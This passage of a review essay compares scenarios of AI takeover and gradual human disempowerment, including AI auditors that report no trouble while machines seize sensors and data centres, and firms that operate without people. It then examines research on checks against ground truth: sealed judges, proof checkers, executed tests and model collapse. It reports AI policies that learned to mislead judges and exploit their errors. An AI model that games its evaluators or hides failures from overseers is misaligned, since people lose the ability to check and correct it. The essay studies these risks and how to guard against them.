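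These corrections keep the AI systems anchored to reality because they depend on what the client could withdraw and what the factory sold. They stop working later, when machines have built most of the sensors and communication links. By then, people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system, which was rewarded in training when no trouble was reported. People also train more sceptical auditors, but these always claim to have found a problem that they can't demonstrate, so their warnings carry no information and people stop listening. Eventually machines seize the sensors and data centres, while the reports still show no trouble.

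The story depends on AI that plans well over long periods and on competition that makes using it unavoidable. It also assumes only about three years between a noticeably strange economy and runaway change. Christiano thought a much slower transition would be significantly less dangerous, because people would have time to solve the problems. He described the story as one in which alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The combination of all three is even less likely. In the 2019 post, he had written that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

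### Firms that trade with one another

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which nobody needs to falsify a report. It begins with software that recommends profitable decisions to managers and soon replaces them. Firms that do not adopt the software fall behind. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, trade with one another until they need nothing from other companies. Critch calls this network the production web. Each firm in it roughly maximizes production, because its software learned from business practices that were productive in the early years.

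The usual checks on the firms fail. Auditors can't trace payments after the firms switch to digital currencies that bypass the banks. Lawyers can't show harm because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and goods are cheap and plentiful. Board members can't tell whether the firms serve people or appease them. Once the firms can operate without human workers, customers or permission, human interests stop affecting them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

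Critch also tells a version in which software replaces engineers before managers, and another in which banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. In the second, countries with loose rules boom, and strict countries relax their rules or lose significance. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one member wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. He concludes that making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, may not change the outcome, so societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

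Competition explains why the firms automate and reinvest, but not who receives the proceeds. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully as its rivals and still pay dividends, which people would spend on food and clean water. The story therefore needs another premise, such as that boards stop reviewing decisions because reviews slow the firm down. Whether a firm could keep its reviews and stay in business depends on how much business it would lose by doing so, and Critch gives no estimate.

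### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over institutions even if every AI system follows its instructions and none deceives people or seizes power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. Payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose the income that lets them influence what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to satisfy its citizens, much like governments funded by oil revenue.

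People might not notice the change, because they could keep getting richer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human spending starts at 70% of an economy and grows by 3% a year, while spending by automated firms starts at 30% and grows by 20%. After 20 years people consume about 80% more than at the start, but their share of spending has fallen to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

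One institution can't easily repair another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it at the same time as it stops depending on them.

Culture could change in a similar way as AI systems produce more of it and choose more of what spreads. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it easily, though it did little harm. AI judges' preference for AI-written text could have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

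### Which premises the experiments support

The training experiments support Christiano's premise that AI checkers will approve work that only looks good, because policies learned to mislead even judges that weren't used to train them. But the researchers could see that the work was useless once they read it, so the experiments don't support his other premise, that people won't be able to recognise bad work when they examine it.

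Using AI auditors to check other AI auditors also helps less if they share errors, as the measurements of commercial models suggest they do. Several layers of AI auditors could plausibly all miss the same fraud, although none of the experiments tested multiple layers.

Critch's premise about competitive pressure has weaker support. In the simulated stock market, two models that had worked out the fundamental value stopped forecasting it once doing so was no longer rewarded. But those forecasters had no customers, running costs or owners, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether a company would lose track of what its buyers want.

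The central premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that institutions stop serving people they do not need. None of the experiments described so far provides evidence for or against it. Its main support is a comparison with oil states, but those states still needed people as officials, soldiers and workers. No country has yet been able to do without people, so there is no direct historical test of the premise.

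### How errors come to light

A natural objection to these scenarios is that failing products, angry customers, lawsuits and broken machines will keep exposing errors, however high the scores are. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Patients developed sepsis whether or not the tool had predicted it, so comparing its alerts with later diagnoses could reveal the error.

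This kind of correction works when the outcome appears fairly soon and people can recognise it and trace it to its cause. The Ponzi scheme and the false earnings in Christiano's story meet these conditions, and people do correct them. He accepts that corrections would work in the early years and doubts only that they would keep up as the economy became harder to understand.

Failing products are less of a problem for Critch's story, because his firms' customers are satisfied. His account of the courts is easier to challenge. Even if antitrust policy focuses on consumers, a town whose water a factory had drained could sue under property or environmental law, however cheap the factory's goods were. Critch would have to explain why those laws fail too.

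The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, perhaps well before the technology arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. Christiano's 2019 post also mentions popular movements for reform and countries that slow down, then fall behind their rivals. But Kulveit and colleagues and Christiano assert which side would win without estimating how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička does not predict a good outcome either, since he thinks the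 conflict itself could be highly disruptive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, the three-year transition in Christiano's story is unlikely, and he says a slower one is less dangerous. A slow transition offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require sudden change.

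Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability, but they think institutions need serious reform and do not want to preserve every bottleneck. They ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation. Clinical trials are slow, but they measure what happens to patients. A simulated trial would replace that measurement with a model's output, so its value would depend on how often someone checked its predictions against results in real patients.

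In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to the idea that large models are becoming self-motivated agents. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relationships among people. The comparison counts against stories in which machines acquire their own goals, but markets and bureaucracies can also drift from the purposes people set for them.

### A simulated market for AI models

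*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smaller system, the market in which benchmark scores influence investment in AI. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In the main version, language models make monthly decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while fixed rules determine what the media and consumers do. In a second version, fixed rules determine everything. A run lasts 40 rounds and ends with 13 benchmarks in use.

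Each developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Its score on a benchmark is

score = sum over areas of (ability × benchmark's weight on that area) + noise

Consumer satisfaction is a similar sum, but the weights are the consumers' needs and there is no noise. Developers cannot see the benchmark weights, so they estimate them from past scores and use the estimates to direct their research. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and consumer satisfaction, giving most weight to the consumers whose needs resembled the benchmark.

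They then tested whether private test questions would narrow the gap. In the simulation, a private benchmark uses somewhat different weights from its public version. When language models made the decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When private benchmarks kept the public weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance.

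Keeping a clinical reasoning benchmark private can backfire. Suppose a developer's model has an ability of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. If the public benchmark weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model is no more useful to a doctor.

Most of the result follows from the scoring rule. The change in a score is the developer's ability in each of the six areas multiplied by the change in that area's weight, then summed. This calculation, applied to abilities at the end of a run, gives the right direction for all 13 benchmarks and most of the size of the change. In the version with fixed rules, 93–96% of the change came from rescoring the same abilities, and very little came from developers altering their research.

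The simulation does add something, because the same calculation gives the wrong direction for three benchmarks if it starts from the developers' initial abilities. It gives the right direction only after research has shifted those abilities towards what the benchmarks reward. That shift depends on which benchmarks the simulation includes. When Dave and colleagues started the fixed-rule version with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened. Four of the 13 results also reverse if only safety-conscious consumers count. The agreement across all ten runs therefore shows that the result is stable under these rules, but doesn't show how often real private benchmarks backfire. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

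The simulation also leaves out the failure that Christiano feared. It scores models on their true abilities plus noise, so no developer can mislead a judge, and consumers always experience those abilities directly. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. This resembles the correction that critics of the scenarios expect, but in the simulation, news of an incident always reaches every actor immediately. A test of Christiano's story would need AI systems that write the incident reports and consumers who have to rely on those reports.

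### What to measure

The scenarios can't supply probabilities, but they suggest what to watch. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely read or watched material that people create. These figures would measure how much people take part but not whether they are well served, since a company could leave most decisions to AI and still make products that people want.

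Other measurements would more directly track the steps where things go wrong in these scenarios. For Critch's production web, statisticians could trace how much of automated firms' output eventually reaches human buyers, including through other firms. For Christiano's story, inspectors could visit a random sample of factories that AI auditors had approved and record how often they could not reach a verdict without asking another AI system. A steady rise in that rate would be an early sign that people were losing the ability to check factories themselves, even if every verdict they did reach was favourable.

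## Tests of ways to tie AI systems back to ground truth

One way to check an AI auditor's report approving a factory is to visit the factory. Researchers have tested several other checks on AI systems, including running code and hiding a judge from the training process. Many of these tests compare the same system with and without the check.

### Self-written tests that a computer runs

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that improves its own description of an existing program. The agent describes each function in plain language, and a language model then recreates the program from those descriptions alone. When the new code fails a test, the agent uses the failure to revise a description.

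The agent also writes the tests, but the loop isn't closed, because the expected result of each test comes from running the original program. For example, Python's standard rounding function rounds 2.5 to 2. If the agent proposes 2.5 as an input, the expected result is 2, and code that returns 3 fails even if the agent believes 3 is correct.

The researchers ran the search with GPT-4o on 20 Python modules and changed only the signal that guided the revisions. They then ran 760 hidden tests on the rewritten code.

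| Signal that guided the revisions | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| True tests | 94.8% |
| Self-written tests, run as code | 93.2% |
| Self-written tests, with much lower coverage of the code | 87.5% |
| An AI judge's score, with no code run | 73.6% |

Cheng and colleagues say that the loop uses no external labels. However, the original program supplies every expected result, and its behaviour is the ground truth in this task. A developer writing a new program has no such reference. If one model wrote both the code and the expected results, it could make the same mistake in both, and the test would pass.

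The comparison with the AI judge also changes two things at once, because the judge ran no code and compared the new code with the description instead of the original program. If a description left out the rounding rule, code that ignored the rule would still match the description. The 19.6-point gap therefore combines the effect of running code with the effect of having the original program as a reference. The judge was still useful, since the pass rate was only about 41% before any revisions.

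The improved descriptions also helped with a task outside the loop. When GPT-4o translated 208 functions into Java, 65.7% of the translations passed all their tests if it saw only the descriptions, compared with 39.7% if it saw only the Python code. This makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned to satisfy its own tests.

### Votes weighted by a tool's result

The majority-vote reward has no reference program, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a partial substitute. For each sampled solution to a mathematics problem, a second model writes a short Python program that redoes the calculation, and a computer runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes (five instead of one in the best setting). Training then rewards every sample that gives the winning answer.

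In the earlier example with the sum of the primes below 20, 30 of 64 samples gave the wrong answer, 78, and 20 gave the correct one, 77. Suppose the check passes 10 of the correct samples and 5 of the wrong ones, and each passing sample counts as five votes. Then 77 gets 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 votes and 78 gets 5 × 5 + 25 = 50, so training strengthens the correct answer. If the check instead passed half of each group, 78 would win by 90 votes to 60. The check helps only if it passes correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

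The weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 comparisons, which covered five small models and three sets of problems. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or one and a half more problems out of 30. Averaged over the three sets, each model gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points.

About half of the AIME gain did not require the tool. Accuracy reached 18.3% when the second model judged the solutions without running code. The check was right only about 73% of the time, and fewer than four in ten of the solutions it passed were correct. Counting only those solutions therefore worked less well than giving them extra weight. With a very small checking model, the winning answers became less reliable than under a plain vote. A safeguard that looks sensible can make training worse, as the penalty for bad formatting did when it increased copying.

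The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A solver can check exactly whether an answer fits all the statements, if the model has translated them correctly. The base model solved 52.1% of these puzzles. Training on the plain majority vote lowered this to 48.6%, while training on the solver-weighted vote raised it to 78.5%.

### Proof checking in mathematics

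Mathematics has the most reliable check. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a program can verify every step. Its chief architect, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that verification depends on a small trusted core and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a trust bottleneck, because no mathematician can personally check every result.

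An AI prover can search freely if a checker rejects every invalid proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, which a separate checker verifies. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes an earlier and weaker arrangement, in which a model went back and forth with ChatGPT to verify its attempts at research problems, and for some problems people picked the best of several attempts.

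By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing Lean versions of its results. Willison (2026) reports that they covered ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. In October, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

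It is unclear whether any of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. If none did, the error is the kind that a proof checker is designed to catch. If one did, the code covered only part of the argument, the code proved a different statement from the one in the paper, or only the written explanation was wrong.

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard claim into a trivial one. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is far shorter. But if an AI system also translates the claim and another AI system approves the translation, the result again depends on a model's judgment.

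Proof checking also leaves out other qualities mathematicians value, such as whether a proof is original and whether anyone needed the question answered. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncredited, in the August proofs.

### A judge hidden from the training process

Robots and self-driving cars have no proof checker, and testing them physically is slow, so developers often rely on a judge trained on data from the same training loop. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a sealed judge, whose data, settings and schedule are hidden from the training process. The ordinary judge still guides training, while the sealed judge is used only to determine whether a new version of the policy replaces the old one.

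The system runs both versions under the same randomly drawn conditions and records the difference between their scores. After each pair of runs, it calculates a range for the true average difference. It keeps the new version if the whole range is above zero and rejects it if the whole range is below zero. If the budget runs out first, it keeps the old version.

The researchers used a wider kind of confidence interval that stays valid however often anyone checks it. With an ordinary 95% interval, a developer who checked after every pair and stopped at the first favourable result would accept worse versions far more often than intended. With the wider interval, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5% per update if the draws are independent of both policies.

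They also split the disagreement between the two judges into two parts:

reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

The judge error is the difference between the reported gain and the true gain on the loop's own data. The transfer gap is the part of that true gain that does not carry over to new conditions.

In simulations with a robot arm, the disagreement came from judge error. In one round, the loop's judge accepted 65 of 196 failures because the arm held the object at the edge of the basket, which looked like success. In 5 of 90 updates, the loop's judge reported a gain while the sealed judge found a loss.

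In simulated driving, this happened in 10 of 45 updates, and the transfer gap was often large. On a scale from 0 to 1, some policies gained about 0.05 points on the frames the loop used for evaluation but lost 0.075 to 0.107 points in Boston, which was not in their training data. Even a perfect judge of the loop's own frames would have approved 8 of those 15 updates. Most of the loss also appeared on new recordings from the training cities, so the unfamiliar city was not the main cause.

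The researchers then ran the sealed test on 76 pairs of driving policies for which they already knew the result on the whole Boston set. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses and none of the 5 pairs with almost no difference.

Fewer bad updates did not always mean a much better final policy. In a driving loop designed to improve, using the sealed judge to decide on updates raised the score from 0.638 to 0.674, while using the loop's own judge raised it to 0.649. Using true scores on the loop's own frames raised it further, to 0.689, because the gains in this loop transferred and the sealed test had left 21 later updates undecided, some of them small gains. With the robot arm, the final success rate rose by 0.18 with the sealed judge and 0.21 with the ordinary one. On new starting positions, the gains were 0.06 and 0.02, respectively.

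Huang, Wan and colleagues also tested one published training step on a full-size electric van. Neither version of the policy completed the 144-metre route, but the newer one got further in all six blind comparisons, by 10 metres on average. Six pairs were too few for the sequential test to be conclusive. Physical tests gave the study its strongest evidence, but far less of it than any other source.

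In the simulations, the sealed judge was itself a proxy, since the driving score comes from a fixed set of rules. Sealing stops the training process from exploiting the judge's errors directly. It does not remove errors that the sealed judge shares with the judge used in training. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, express this as

measured gain = true gain + λ × (increase in the training judge's bias)

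where λ is the degree to which the second judge has the same bias. Suppose a policy's training score rises by 10 points, of which 4 reflect better answers and 6 come from longer answers that the judge overrates. A second judge with λ = 0 would measure a gain of 4 points, one with λ = 0.5 would measure 7, and one with λ = 1 would measure all 10. When the policies trained from Llama misled gpt-oss-120b, λ was probably close to 1, because the small judges had imitated that model. A small set of problems with known answers, like the one that showed when to stop majority-vote training, avoids this bias.

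### How self-improvement papers measure their results

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers keep the signal that selects changes separate from the one that measures the result. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements help it make further improvements, and read 114 eligible ones posted up to mid-October 2026. Ninety of these papers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

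A system can appear to improve when it hasn't if the same test is used to choose changes and measure progress. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that have no effect, scores each on a noisy test, and keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the system will keep about four changes on average, and its final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the average score. The expected gain on a fresh, unbiased test is zero.

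In 8 of the 90 papers, the headline result came entirely from the signal used to select changes, and in another 21 it came partly from that signal (32% in total). Only 60% of the papers tested the system on tasks not used in selection, and 22% ran the whole loop more than once and evaluated the results independently. Nineteen percent included a control, such as random feedback, that would show how much of the gain came from selection alone.

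These percentages probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant proposed most of the codes, and people checked only some of them. In a random sample of 29 papers, the assistant first coded 28% as basing their headline result at least partly on the selecting signal. After human coding and review by a third reader, the figure was 45%. The third reader agreed with the human coder in 174 of 177 disagreements. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%.

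A reported gain can be real even when the same signal is used twice. In *SpecForge*, hidden tests confirmed almost all of the gain. But readers need a separate measurement to tell a real gain from a lucky selection. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, so the percentages may not apply to AI research in general.

### Real data in the training mix

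Developers can also add outside evidence to the training data. A language model learns by assigning high probability to the text it sees, so a new model trained only on an older model's output can at best become an exact copy of the older model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) concludes that a model trained purely to imitate itself has no direction in which to improve.

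In practice the copy is worse, because any training set is finite. If an answer should appear 1% of the time, it will be missing from a sample of 100 outputs about 37% of the time. If the next model learns only from a sample without the answer, the answer can never return. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ, and show that it shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*N* each round, where *N* is the number of outputs per round. With 100 outputs per round, half of the diversity is gone after about 69 rounds. This is a simple version of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in language models in 2024. Models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose rare cases and eventually degenerate.

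Ignoring sampling noise, if a share α of each training set is real data and the rest comes from the previous model, each round of training closes a fraction α of the remaining gap between the model and the real distribution. With 10% real data, 12% of the original gap is left after 20 rounds.

The amount of real data matters as well as its share. If two answers should each appear half the time, we can calculate how far one answer's frequency typically strays from 50% in the long run.

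| Training examples per round | Share that is real | Typical distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 50 points |
| 100 | 1% | 29 points |
| 100 | 10% | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.5 points |

With no real data, one answer eventually takes over completely. The last row has a tenth of the proportion of real data in the row above it but ten times as many real examples, and its results stay much closer to the truth. In this model, the number of real examples per round largely determines the result.

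The share of real data can fall towards zero without harm, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original gap is left after 99 rounds, and the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that a model must degenerate whenever the share of real data falls towards zero. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) still attributes that claim to Zenil's earlier work.

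Their main objection is that the amount of real data doesn't show whether a system still has an independent source of evidence that can prove it wrong, which they argue is what matters. A chess program can improve using only games it generates itself, because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can train entirely on its own proofs if a checker rejects the bad ones. But a large amount of real text may correct very little if the model has already learned what is in it.

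The training experiments mostly support this argument. The models that collapsed under the majority-vote reward trained on real competition problems from outside sources, but the reward contained no evidence about the answers. *SpecForge* generated its own descriptions, code and test inputs, and it improved because the original program determined the correct results. The urn-like model of resampling is still useful for training by imitation, where the data are the only source of correction, but it is too simple to predict how fast a real language model would degrade.

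### LIBOR and SOFR

For decades, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. It was based on statements from banks that used the rate themselves. Every day, each bank on a panel of large banks stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks, whether or not it had borrowed anything at that rate. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of these statements and averaged the rest.

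Discarding the extremes limited each bank's influence without removing it. Suppose 16 banks submit rates of 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%. The middle eight average 5.085%. If the bank at 5.05% instead submits 5.20%, its figure is discarded, but the middle eight now run from 5.06% to 5.13% and their average rises to 5.095%. A trader receiving the three-month rate on a $10 billion contract would gain about $250,000.

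Traders at several banks asked their colleagues to adjust submissions, and in 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to settle the first major case. During the financial crisis, banks also had a common reason to submit low rates, because high borrowing costs would have made them look weak. Trimming and averaging cannot correct an error that most of the panel makes in the same direction, just as adding more AI judges cannot remove a bias they share.

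Unsecured loans between banks for periods of several months had also become rare, so even honest submissions were often estimates based on little recent evidence, though they still produced a precise number every day.

Banks stopped submitting rates for dollar LIBOR in mid-2023. Its main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. SOFR is the volume-weighted median rate on more than a trillion dollars a day of overnight loans backed by US government bonds. A bank can no longer change the benchmark by stating a different number, because it would have to lend or borrow enormous sums at bad prices. The programmed traders in the forecasting market had a similar effect, because they acted on the stock's value whatever the forecasts were.

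Replacing LIBOR with SOFR made the benchmark much harder to manipulate, but it also changed what the benchmark measures. LIBOR was meant to include the risk that a bank might fail to repay, while SOFR is based on loans backed by government bonds, which carry almost none of that risk. SOFR therefore gives less protection to a lender whose own borrowing costs rise in a banking crisis. Rates based on real transactions can also be volatile. On September 17, 2019, when cash ran short in the market for these loans, SOFR jumped from 2.43% to 5.25%.

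Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they replace a judge's opinion of an essay with a check of its facts. The fact check is more reliable, but it covers only part of what they wanted to know. LIBOR is only one case, and the banks manipulated it knowingly, whereas an AI policy can learn to exploit a judge without intending to.

### Goals without a quick check

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code, learned judges and a model's assessment of itself. They observe that systems improve more convincingly with more reliable signals, but describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The more reliable signals also cover fewer tasks. For example, no program can check whether a research question is worth years of work.

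Partial checks still help on such tasks. The survey describes ResearchArena, a test in which AI agents carried out research projects and wrote papers about them. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviewers who also examined the code and results found these scores too favourable. They could detect some of the exaggeration, but they could not settle whether the research was important.

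Outside evidence can also show that an internal measure has stopped working. In another project from the survey, an AI system trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human help. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target did not improve. The system noticed this and began to treat a very high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could do so only because it still had the external result to compare with the internal score.

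A loop can pass all its checks and still optimize for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Chen, Wang and Qu call this frame lock-in, and note that no quantity measured inside the loop would reveal it. For example, an agent that makes a program faster every week may pass every test long after users have stopped needing it. Someone has to review the goal itself, and the survey's ranking of signals does not help with that.

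The survey also concludes that nobody has established how little outside evidence is enough. One experiment it describes suggests that a small amount can have a large effect. Models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the revisions informative again. But the researchers measured how much the answers changed, which doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

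There may be no single minimum rate of outside checks that works for every system. In the mathematical models of spot checks, the required rate ranged from 1% to 28% depending on how the operator paid the judges. In the resampling model, the number of real examples mattered more than their share of the data. A developer would therefore have to measure the rate for each system by gradually reducing the outside checks and comparing the results with a held-out set of true answers, then repeat the measurement after further training.
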